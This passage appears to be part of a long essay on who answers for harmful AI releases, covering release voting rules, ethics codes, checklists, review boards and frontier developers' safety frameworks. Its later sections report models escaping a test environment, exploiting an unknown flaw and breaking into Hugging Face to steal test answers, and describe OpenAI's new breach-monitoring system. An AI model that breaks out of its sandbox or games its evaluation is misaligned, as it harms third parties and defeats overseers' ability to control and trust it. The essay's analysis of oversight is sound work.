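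This reply shows that a firm and its managers can both be to blame, but investigators could still give up once the firm has paid. An inquiry into a harmful release therefore needs to establish both what the company did wrong and which people acted wrongly in the course of it. If it finds that no individual was at fault, it should explain why.

List also rejects French's idea that companies have the same rights as other moral persons. He thinks companies matter only because of what they do for people and perhaps animals, so they should have legal rights, such as the right to own property, only where this benefits those who matter in their own right. On this view, accepting blame for a harmful model does not give a company a right to be left alone.

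### Choosing the procedure

Particular people decided that the three reviewers would vote finding by finding. The usual conditions for individual blame apply to that decision, even if Velasquez is right that companies are never responsible for anything.

The choice of rule affects which mistakes the company makes. In an earlier paper on how groups should combine their members' judgements, List (2005) considers both whether the group's views are consistent and whether they are true. Suppose each reviewer is right about each finding 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the model meets all three conditions, voting finding by finding releases it 72% of the time, and a single majority vote on the whole model releases it 52% of the time. If the model fails one condition, voting finding by finding wrongly releases it about 8.3% of the time, and the single vote about 4.5%. Voting finding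 by finding therefore holds back fewer good models but releases nearly twice as many bad ones of this kind. A company might reasonably choose either rule, depending on how much harm a bad release would do, but it should be aware of the trade-off.

How much blame the designers deserve depends on what they should have known. Few managers have read about voting paradoxes, and a first failure of this kind might be an honest oversight. Still, the designers could easily have added a final question asking each reviewer whether the model should be released, and required a discussion whenever the answers did not match the findings. Managers who keep the old rule after a reviewer has reported such a mismatch no longer have the excuse of ignorance.

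The hiring tool that turned away women over fifty went wrong in a similar way. The testers followed their instructions and may have done nothing wrong. The person who wrote the instructions didn't include tests for combinations of sex and age, and should have known to include them, because discrimination against older women is a familiar problem in hiring.

In a doctoral thesis, Salviato argues that companies cannot truly deserve blame, because they lack autonomy, but thinks it is useful to treat them as responsible. Salviato also gives individuals two kinds of responsibility, one for direct involvement in wrongdoing and one for the structure of the company. Under the second, a director who never saw a model's file could have to answer for how the company reviews its models.

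List would require a powerful organisation working where the stakes are high to show, before it received a charter or licence, that its procedures made it fit to be held responsible. On this view, the ferry company should never have been allowed to run ferries if it could not have met that test. For an AI developer, the proposal would mean that a regulator inspects the release procedure before the first release and can ask who chose the voting rule and why.

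## Codes of conduct and checklists

Testers would have found the hiring tool's problem with women over fifty before release if their instructions had included one more line, such as "report the shortlisting rate for every combination of sex and age group". Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* includes a reminder to consider overlapping groups.

If a company requires a test for every product and the figures in a report, every product gets tested, whether the tester is conscientious or in a hurry. A manager who knows no statistics can check whether the figures are in the report. New employees can quickly learn from the rule something the company may have found out through a lawsuit.

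Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021) make a similar case in *Accountability in AI*. Three of the four worked for Playtech, a gambling software supplier, and they describe testing models that flag gamblers at risk of harm. They argue that colleagues and outsiders can review and challenge a documented process, which the company can then improve. Their tests showed that one operator's model worked better for women than for men. A correction cut by 44% the gap between the sexes in the share of true cases the model caught, but made the model somewhat less accurate overall. A rule can require a company to measure such a gap, but somebody still has to decide whether closing it is worth the lost accuracy.

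### What a rule leaves to judgement

A checklist can include only the harms its writers have thought of. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that people's professions and workplaces affect which problems they recognise as ethical. They interviewed 14 people who design or oversee AI systems for fighting human trafficking. Some features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. An engineer may see this as a question about accuracy, while a sex worker may worry about surveillance. A team could truthfully tick "we labelled the data using accepted indicators" and never discuss who would be harmed by the mistakes.

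A checklist can include the question "Who might this harm that we have not considered?" This gives people a reason to stop and think, but the quality of the answer depends on the person who gives it.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose the company that makes the hiring tool tells its teams to collect as little personal data as possible, and also to test for gaps between age groups. Many CVs omit the applicant's age, so a team that runs the test has to collect data the product doesn't otherwise need. The company can decide which rule takes priority in this case, but it cannot do so in advance for every pair of rules. As Mittelstadt points out, there is no universally accepted ranking of principles.

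Vague wording can hide a conflict inside a single rule. Two engineers could both sign a code that requires a hiring tool to be fair, but disagree about what "fair" means. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the required qualification. The tool shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, so it picks 40 men and 24 women. One engineer thinks this is fair because equally qualified people have the same chance, while the other thinks it is unfair because men are more likely to be shortlisted. The tool can meet both standards only by shortlisting some people who lack the qualification.

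Professional bodies have tried to deal with this by combining general aims with detailed clauses. ACM and IEEE-CS, two of the largest associations in computing, did so in their joint *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. According to its preamble, details without aspirations can become "legalistic and tedious", and aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty". Mittelstadt thinks the two associations' codes are still too short and theoretical to show a developer what to do.

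### Whether reading a code changes what developers do

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it works as one. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

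Participants then read 11 scenarios, seven of them based on dilemmas that developers had posted on an online forum. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario.

One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less whenever they detected an official test. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write software that cheated in this way. These were 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of conduct and 21 of the 56 who had not.

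The experiment measured only what people said they would do, and its comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so it tested whether a code adds anything to a general appeal. With only about fifty professionals in each group, it would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed the answers of one developer in ten. The company was also imaginary, so participants could not lose their jobs for breaking its rules. Still, a large effect on people who had just read the code should have shown up somewhere in the 11 scenarios.

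A news story may have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. When asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might choose better if they saw how their own decisions resemble well-known scandals. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about Volkswagen, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the experiment cannot show whether the same pattern holds for professionals.

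Research on corporate codes has produced mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. This count does not show how large the effects were or whether they would last outside a simulation. In a 1996 study of information-systems staff, Susan Harrington found that codes had little effect on computer abuse such as writing viruses or sabotaging a competitor's security. People's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect. This fits the interviews in which AI developers agreed that harm was possible but thought dealing with it was someone else's job. A code is little help to people who believe it applies to others.

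A code can be useful to a company even if reading it changes few minds. Managers can use it to train new staff and to discipline those who break rules they have signed, and employees can cite it when refusing an order. None of these uses was part of the experiment, in which each participant decided alone.

### A checklist that practitioners helped to write

Unlike codes, checklists interrupt the work. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed an AI fairness checklist with 48 product managers, engineers, designers and other staff from 12 technology companies. They held 14 interviews, drafted a list, and revised it after two rounds of workshops. Participants suggested changes to each item and marked items that would be especially easy or difficult for their team.

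Most of the companies had no established process for handling fairness. Engineers noticed problems by chance and discussed them with nearby colleagues. One participant said that when a team has too much to do, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". Another had no scheduled time to raise concerns and could do so only by being an "annoying squeaky wheel". Junior staff worried about the effect on their careers. Several participants wanted something like the "big red button" in software security, which would let anyone raise the alarm without becoming known as a troublemaker.

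Participants also expected people to misuse a checklist. One feared that "highly procedural processes" would lead to "really procedural understandings of fairness". Another remembered software teams that completed a security checklist and wrongly concluded that their product was secure. A third thought that any item based on a numeric target would be easy to game.

Madaio and colleagues therefore left out numerical targets. Their items ask teams to "scrutinize" a system's purpose for possible harm to different groups and to define their own fairness criteria. This makes the items harder to game, but it also makes compliance harder to check, and easy checking is one of the main advantages of a written rule. A manager cannot tell from a tick whether a team scrutinised anything. Release thresholds are much easier to check, but a team can aim for the number and ignore everything it doesn't measure.

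Two kinds of checklist item seemed particularly hard to carry out. Most participants agreed that they should ask the people affected by a system for their views, but said they lacked the money or methods to do it. Teams that tested for fairness before release typically had no process for monitoring it afterwards, although they did monitor speed and revenue. In the hiring case, the only fairness monitoring after release would then be the analyst's monthly figures, which nobody read.

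The study shows what practitioners want from a checklist, but it did not test whether teams that used one built fairer products. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues on how teams adapt the list to their own work, notes that general-purpose resources are often not specific enough to use. Lu and colleagues similarly describe the field's checklists and templates as ad hoc prompts that leave practitioners to find their own solutions.

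### What happened when surgeons used checklists

Researchers have measured the effects of checklists much more thoroughly in surgery. The World Health Organization drew up a list of 19 items for surgical teams to confirm aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks, for example, that it has the right patient, that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and that nobody has left a sponge inside the body.

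Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to Canada. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

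The study had no control group, so part of the fall may have had other causes. The researchers thought a general trend unlikely because the study took less than a year, but they could not rule out that staff took more care because they knew they were being studied. The list clearly helped people remember some steps. Among patients who needed antibiotics, the share who received them at the right time rose from 56% to 83%.

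Better memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. At one hospital, 94% of patients received all six tracked safety steps both before and after it adopted the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist also required the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses to introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong. None of the eight hospitals had held formal briefings like this before. These conversations may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how well teams held them.

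Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the surgical safety checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after the checklist's introduction at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 procedures. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

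The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario, since the data are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, as well as with a small rise. They are not compatible with anything like the near-halving at the eight hospitals, which a study this large should have detected.

### Why the results differed

One explanation is that staff in Ontario completed the form without doing what it described. From mid-2010 the province's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but these were their own figures. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (The Hospitalist, 2014) covers an editorial about the study by Harvard patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape. Urbach and colleagues point to a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory and found that staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose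 teams had completed it. But this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because teams may be more likely to skip steps when a patient is already in danger.

*Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026), an audit of a hospital in Sudan, found that compliance was especially low for checklist items that required people to talk to each other. Staff had recorded team introductions in only 22 of 101 operations. Items like these may be the ones that matter most.

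The original study may also have overestimated the effect. Studies that compare outcomes before and after a change are less reliable than randomised trials, and hospitals are more likely to publish good results. *Safety of surgery*, a 2024 assessment of earlier meta-analyses, found that they consistently reported lower rates of death and complications, but rated overall confidence in their results as "critically low". A 2016 review of 25 studies reached the conclusion in its title, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*.

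Hospitals in South Carolina had more success with surgical checklists than those in Ontario. *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change*, by Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, describes a voluntary twelve-part programme in which each hospital formed a team of clinical and executive leaders to introduce the list. Deaths fell by 22%, according to Turley, Elam and Brindle (2023) in *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*. The contrast suggests, but does not prove, that checklists work when staff choose them and fail when managers impose them.

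The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Hospitals that volunteer for a long safety programme may be better run, and might have improved without it. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals there used some kind of educational programme or other special measure. The hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than those that adopted it late.

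Turley and colleagues interviewed 51 surgical staff and administrators in five rich countries, and their findings help explain how compulsion might do damage. A Canadian administrator remembered managers telling staff, "You'll do it or else." Some interviewees did not know whether anyone had ever changed their hospital's checklist. Those whose teams had changed it often felt more responsible for it, and some of the changes fixed real faults. Under the standard checklist, the team discusses possible blood loss just before the first cut. A British anaesthetist's team moved this discussion to a meeting before each case, because matching blood can take an hour to get and the patient is already asleep by the time of the first cut. A team would understandably stop taking a question seriously if it always came too late to act on the answer. These are opinions about what worked, with no figures on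 deaths.

### What carries over to AI

Airlines had similar problems. After several crashes in the 1980s that investigators connected with misused checklists, researchers found that aircraft manufacturers often wrote the lists and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that seemed to duplicate other checks. Madaio and colleagues drew on this research when they arranged their own list by stage of development, so that each question would come up when teams already paused. Fitting a checklist to the way people work probably matters in any field. The warning from Ontario about self-reported figures probably applies widely too, since an AI company that requires a checklist and then counts completed forms will learn very little about whether anyone used it properly.

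A large, measurable benefit is harder to expect from checklists in AI than in surgery. The surgical checklist reminded surgeons to do things already known to work, such as giving antibiotics in time to prevent infections. AI developers have few such steps for fairness. A surgical team is also together in one room for a few hours, while the sixty people behind a hiring tool may work on it for months without all meeting.

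Surgeons also learn quickly whether a patient has died, whereas Mittelstadt observes that developers may never find out what effect their decisions had. Even a company that did find out would have trouble measuring the benefit of a checklist. Suppose 10% of a company's products cause serious harm, and a checklist reduces this to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the company would need to follow about 3,200 products released before it adopted the checklist and as many released after. Microsoft's programme for sensitive uses handles some 450 cases a year, and at that rate the comparison would take about fourteen years.

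Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a better model for AI checklists than surgery. Engineers use checklists to confirm that the right people have met and discussed a building's risks, many of which nobody can list in advance. There is little research on whether this works, partly because buildings take so long to complete.

### Whether checklists weaken moral judgement

Critics of checklists worry less about careless ticking than about the loss of moral judgement, a skill that people improve by using it. If a company's forms tell engineers what to look for, the engineers get less practice at looking. After a few years they may complete forms well but miss unusual problems that the forms do not cover. Philosophers call this moral deskilling. Box-ticking makes it worse, because a complete form lets people feel that they have dealt with the ethics of a project.

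Madaio and colleagues noticed that most AI ethics checklists consist of yes-or-no questions, which make complicated decisions look like simple compliance. One of their participants said that companies reward product managers for looking as if they have done the right thing. Managers rewarded this way have a strong incentive to fill in a checklist rather than discuss the ethical problem.

The argument that checklists weaken judgement assumes that engineers would otherwise exercise it. Some would, but participants in the same study described colleagues who wanted to do the right thing and did not know what to ask. For these colleagues, answering a question like "Which groups might this system serve badly?" may be their first practice in using judgement. The effect of checklists on judgement probably depends on how the items are worded and whether anybody discusses the answers. Researchers could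 test this by giving new cases to engineers who had used a checklist for several years and to others who had not, and comparing how many problems each group noticed.

A checklist can be useful even if it does not improve anyone's judgement. A junior tester who thinks a product is unfair usually has to interrupt a meeting and question the work of someone more senior. If the form includes a question about older women, answering it is part of the tester's job. The senior colleague may still be annoyed, but it is harder to blame the tester for answering an official question than for raising a personal objection.

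The form also creates a record, which the law now requires some companies to keep. That record can be false, as Ontario's figures may have been, and staff who think the form is only for show will not take care to fill it in accurately. But if a manager ticks "tested for all combinations of sex and age" when nobody ran the test, an investigator can later use the false record to show who made the claim and when.

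An honest record matters even more for people higher up. Suppose a tester writes "not tested: women over fifty" on the checklist, and the vice president signs the release with that line on the page. The release goes ahead, but the vice president can no longer claim that nobody mentioned the problem.

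## Review boards, ethics offices and the power to stop a release

A vice president can approve the release of a hiring tool even after reading that it was not tested on women over fifty. Whether anyone else can stop the release depends on how much power the company has given its reviewers. Companies use the word "review" whether their reviewers have a lot of power or very little.

### Advice, approval and veto

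If reviewers can only advise, a vice president can still release a tool they have said is not ready. If the company requires their approval, the tool cannot go on sale until they agree. If they have a veto, the release goes ahead unless they stop it.

A required approval and a veto both stop a release when a reviewer objects, but they differ when no reviewer has time to look. Suppose product teams propose 40 releases a month and the ethics office can examine 30. If every release needs approval, after half a year 60 releases are waiting and their teams are complaining to the chief executive. If the office only has a veto, 60 products have by then gone on sale without review. A company that requires approval therefore soon notices that it has too few reviewers, but one that relies on a veto may not find out until something goes wrong.

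Advice can still matter if somebody powerful reads it, because a manager who ignored a written warning may have to explain why. Much advice has no such reader. OpenAI has announced a council whose members will advise on where useful capability ends and potential misuse begins. Their influence will depend on whether anyone must respond to their advice.

A reviewer's power to stop a release also depends on who can remove them. A veto has little effect if its holder reports to the vice president whose release it would stop.

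### A test for symbolic ethics offices

Outsiders can rarely watch a review, so they need another way to tell whether an ethics office has any effect. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, call an office symbolic if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but does not change what the organisation does. Its staff may still be sincere and give thoughtful advice. This test considers only behaviour because outsiders cannot observe intentions.

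Biddle and colleagues borrow from a 1971 theory about why some departments have power over others, where power means being able to get people to do something they would not otherwise do. On this theory a department has power only if it meets three conditions, each to at least some degree:

- It copes with uncertainty that affects the rest of the organisation. Nobody can be sure how users, regulators or the people a system judges will react to it, so an office that influences design decisions is managing a real risk for the company.
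- It is hard to replace. An AI ethics office needs people who understand ethics, know enough about the technology to spot a technical choice that could hurt someone, and can work with engineers who are in a hurry.
- It is central. Its work connects with the work of many other departments, and if it stopped, the organisation's main business would quickly suffer.

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 to advise it on hard questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year, and Google's research teams were free to ignore their recommendations. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, following criticism of the membership from inside and outside the company.

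The council fails the test, which requires an office to meet all three conditions. Its members might have been hard to replace, but it was not central, since closing it did not interrupt any of Google's work, and Biddle and colleagues see no sign that it was coping with uncertainty. Google closed the council before it had done any work, so this is a judgement about its design. The people who protested against its membership changed Google's behaviour within nine days, and the council probably could not have done as much in a year.

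Biddle and colleagues accept the objection that a powerless office might still do some good, for example by putting up posters that make a researcher stop and think. They do not claim that every company with a powerless office is ethics washing. An office with power does not guarantee good conduct either. It may be too small for the company it oversees, or it may let products skip review when a deadline is close. It may even help hide misconduct while enforcing the rules on something else, such as consent from research subjects.

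According to Biddle and colleagues, an ethics office can become central by training the whole workforce. But if the training works, engineers learn to spot ethical problems themselves and the office becomes easier to replace. If an office must be hard to replace to have power, it would lose power just as the company's conduct improved.

Centrality is also hard to achieve for any department that prevents rare disasters. Everybody notices within a month if a company closes its payroll office, but if it closes an ethics office that prevents one scandal every five years, releases speed up and nothing seems wrong. A company can deal with this by requiring the office's approval for every release, since closing the office would then halt all releases until somebody changed the rule.

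The paper lists questions for journalists, auditors and regulators, including several about the office's budget, staff and qualifications. The most useful questions are probably whether the office can refuse a project and whether it ever has. A record with no refusals is hard to interpret, because the reviewers may be timid or the teams may drop bad projects before anybody has to refuse them. An investigator could tell these explanations apart by asking how many projects changed between the first submission and the release.

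### Why companies close ethics teams

Biddle and colleagues describe three kinds of pressure that could make an ethics office important to a company. Customers and campaigners can demand better conduct, governments can require it, and executives, investors, hard-to-replace workers or other powerful people in or around the company can insist on it. Any of these pressures can disappear. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company fired its machine-learning ethics team. A month later it dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers.

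Microsoft's cuts were more selective. In March 2023 it laid off its ethics and society team, whose members had helped product designers apply the company's principles and could raise problems early in a product's design. It kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules and runs the reviews that every product has to go through.

The most demanding part of that procedure is the review of sensitive uses, which handles nearly nine cases a week. Teams must report such uses, and the reviewers respond with guidance and extra requirements. This caseload connects the reviewers to many product teams, which is part of being central, but it does not show how often they changed or stopped a project. Microsoft has turned down some sensitive work. Its president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that the company had refused to supply facial recognition for a Californian law enforcement agency's cars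 and body cameras, because the technology would have led officers to stop too many innocent women and members of minorities.

All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that runs a responsible technology job board, reported in 2025 that jobs in the field were shifting from ethics to compliance. The theory of departmental power would predict this shift, because when a government can fine a company, the people who know how to avoid the fine become hard to replace. A compliance officer may therefore have more power over a release than an ethicist ever had, but only on matters the law covers. If no law yet requires fairness tests for combinations of sex and age, a compliance officer might have no reason to ask for them, though an ethicist might.

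### A separate office or the product team

Some companies leave ethics mainly to the people who build and sell the product. They make hundreds of small decisions that no reviewer sees, such as which old job applications to include in the training data, and they can fix problems early, when doing so is easier. But they also have launch dates and sales targets, which can bias their judgment. For example, a vice president who has promised the sales team a launch this quarter is a poor judge of whether the tool is ready.

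Reviewers in a separate office have no launch date to meet, but they know less about the product and often see it late. A separate office can also make engineers less careful. Many developers Widder and Nafus interviewed thought addressing harm was someone else's job, and an ethics office gives them someone specific to leave it to.

The standard way auditors divide up this work is called the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published the current version in 2020. Under the model, the managers who make and sell a product are responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk, compliance or ethics set rules for those managers, advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check on both groups and report to the board of directors.

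In the hiring case, the product manager and the vice president would be responsible for the risk that the tool discriminates. The ethics office would write the rule that testers must report results for every combination of sex and age, and would ask for those results. An internal auditor would check that someone had read them.

The main advantage of the model is that the ethics office never takes responsibility for the risk away from managers. This is harder to maintain when the office also approves releases, because a product manager can then say "ethics cleared it", as some managers say of lawyers. A company can prevent this by making the vice president answer for the release and the reviewer answer for the quality of the review. If the reviewer missed something in the file, both would then have to account for it.

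Banks had used a version of the three lines of defence model for years before the 2008 financial crisis, and it did not protect them. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the model had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and the staff who were supposed to challenge the traders lacked the status to do so. A company that adopts the model therefore still has to make sure that its ethics reviewers have enough status to challenge a vice president successfully.

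### Who decides at the frontier developers

The largest AI developers have published more about these decisions than most companies have, because their safety frameworks set out who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. A model that reaches the High threshold for any of these needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

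At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reads the test results, judges which thresholds a model has reached and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and appoints the group's members and chair. That person can decide without consulting the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

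OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework, but it was still applying these thresholds in September.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report assessing the danger from its models and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. Internal experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about training and release.

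The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk competitors are already causing. Someone first has to notice that the case depends on this argument, and the executives who make the case are best placed to notice.

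| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with criticism from other staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board can do | Review and reverse any decision | Receive the decision, or approve the report where the case rests on competitors' risks |
| Who can change the rules | Chief executive or a delegate, on the group's recommendation | The board, consulting the Trust, on a proposal from the two executives |

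On paper, the Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than OpenAI's advisers, because the officer's duties include approving decisions about training and release. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, but it gives staff some protection against being overruled in secret, since at least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report. At OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisers' recommendation.

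Google DeepMind gives these decisions to committees. Its Launch Review forum approves new models, and the February 2025 version of its safety framework named several councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that could approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) A committee brings more kinds of expertise to a decision than a chief executive acting alone. But outsiders who want an explanation need to know whom to ask, and the name of a post helps them more than the name of a council.

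### Anthropic's promise to pause

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, regardless of what other companies did. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standards if other companies don't.

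Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy commits Anthropic to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a model that can greatly speed up AI research. It also commits Anthropic to a delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. Many people worry about a different situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

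The disagreement about the rewrite is mostly over whether a pause by one company would help. Anthropic's argument is strong if the other companies would carry on anyway. But if a pause by a leading company would push rivals or governments to act, the old promise was valuable because it applied when stopping was expensive. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI may do this only if it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

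The company followed a procedure when it changed the promise, and published the new text with its reasons. But no threshold required the change. The company's leaders judged that the old rule no longer suited the market. A board that can amend a policy is not bound by it, although employees are.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of earlier changes, some of them small. In 2024 the company admitted finishing a round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. Reporting a three-day delay shows that the company takes its rule seriously, and six months may well be a better interval, but the company still missed its own deadline and then set a longer one.

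Although Anthropic weakened its promise to stop, it made a stronger promise to justify carrying on. The rewrite introduced the Risk Reports, and in April the company gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of them and to approve the reviewers.

### The dispute over OpenAI's critical threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that two models had broken out of a closed test environment. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not released. They used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

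The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of any model with Critical cyber capability until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A model has this capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

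Several outside experts told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, that the break-in seemed to meet the threshold. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed it, but that this could be disputed because nobody had shown that the flaws were of the most severe kind. That objection applies only to the first description. Under the second, people could still argue about whether the attack was new in kind and whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target.

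OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but said it was conducting a review with oversight from the board's committee. Thirteen days later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) put earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. It did not separately mention the unreleased model that had taken part in the break-in.

This was the second argument of the year about the framework's wording. In February, safety experts complained that OpenAI had used GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High cyber capability, without the required protections against a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that these applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework mentions that ability when it describes the risk, but its requirement for large-scale use inside the company has no such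 condition. Both readings are possible, and OpenAI decided which one to apply.

The published threshold was useful in both disputes because outsiders could quote it. They would have found it much harder to question a company that had promised only to be careful. But they had no right to an answer, so the company was only partly accountable.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

The same August post concerned a different model, Astra, which played no part in the break-in. OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, and paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the slowdown.

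OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Other work on Astra continued where it met the new security rules, so the halt was only partial. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet rated the model Critical. In any case, the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and the company decides when it has done so.

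In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still promising the update on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing thresholds and announced that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. The large training run had restarted on 28 August. Less than four weeks had passed since OpenAI first said it could not rule out the rating.

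OpenAI published some of its evidence. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But the framework doesn't specify how many refusals are enough, and Astra still accepted about one in twelve forbidden requests, which other safeguards have to catch. OpenAI judged that the refusals and other safeguards together were good enough, and the framework assigns that decision to the chief executive or a delegate.

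The procedure's threshold forced people at OpenAI to ask whether Astra was too dangerous to develop as usual, and the company delayed valuable work because of the answer. But people decided what the answer was, how much work to stop and when to start again. OpenAI has described its own practice in much the same way, saying that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

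OpenAI left less to judgement in its new monitoring system. Automated detectors monitor the model's internal activity during training and tests and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the system finds a probable breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is the default, so anyone who wants to continue an expensive training run has to produce evidence that it is safe to ignore the alarm.

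A rule of this kind works only where the company applies it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

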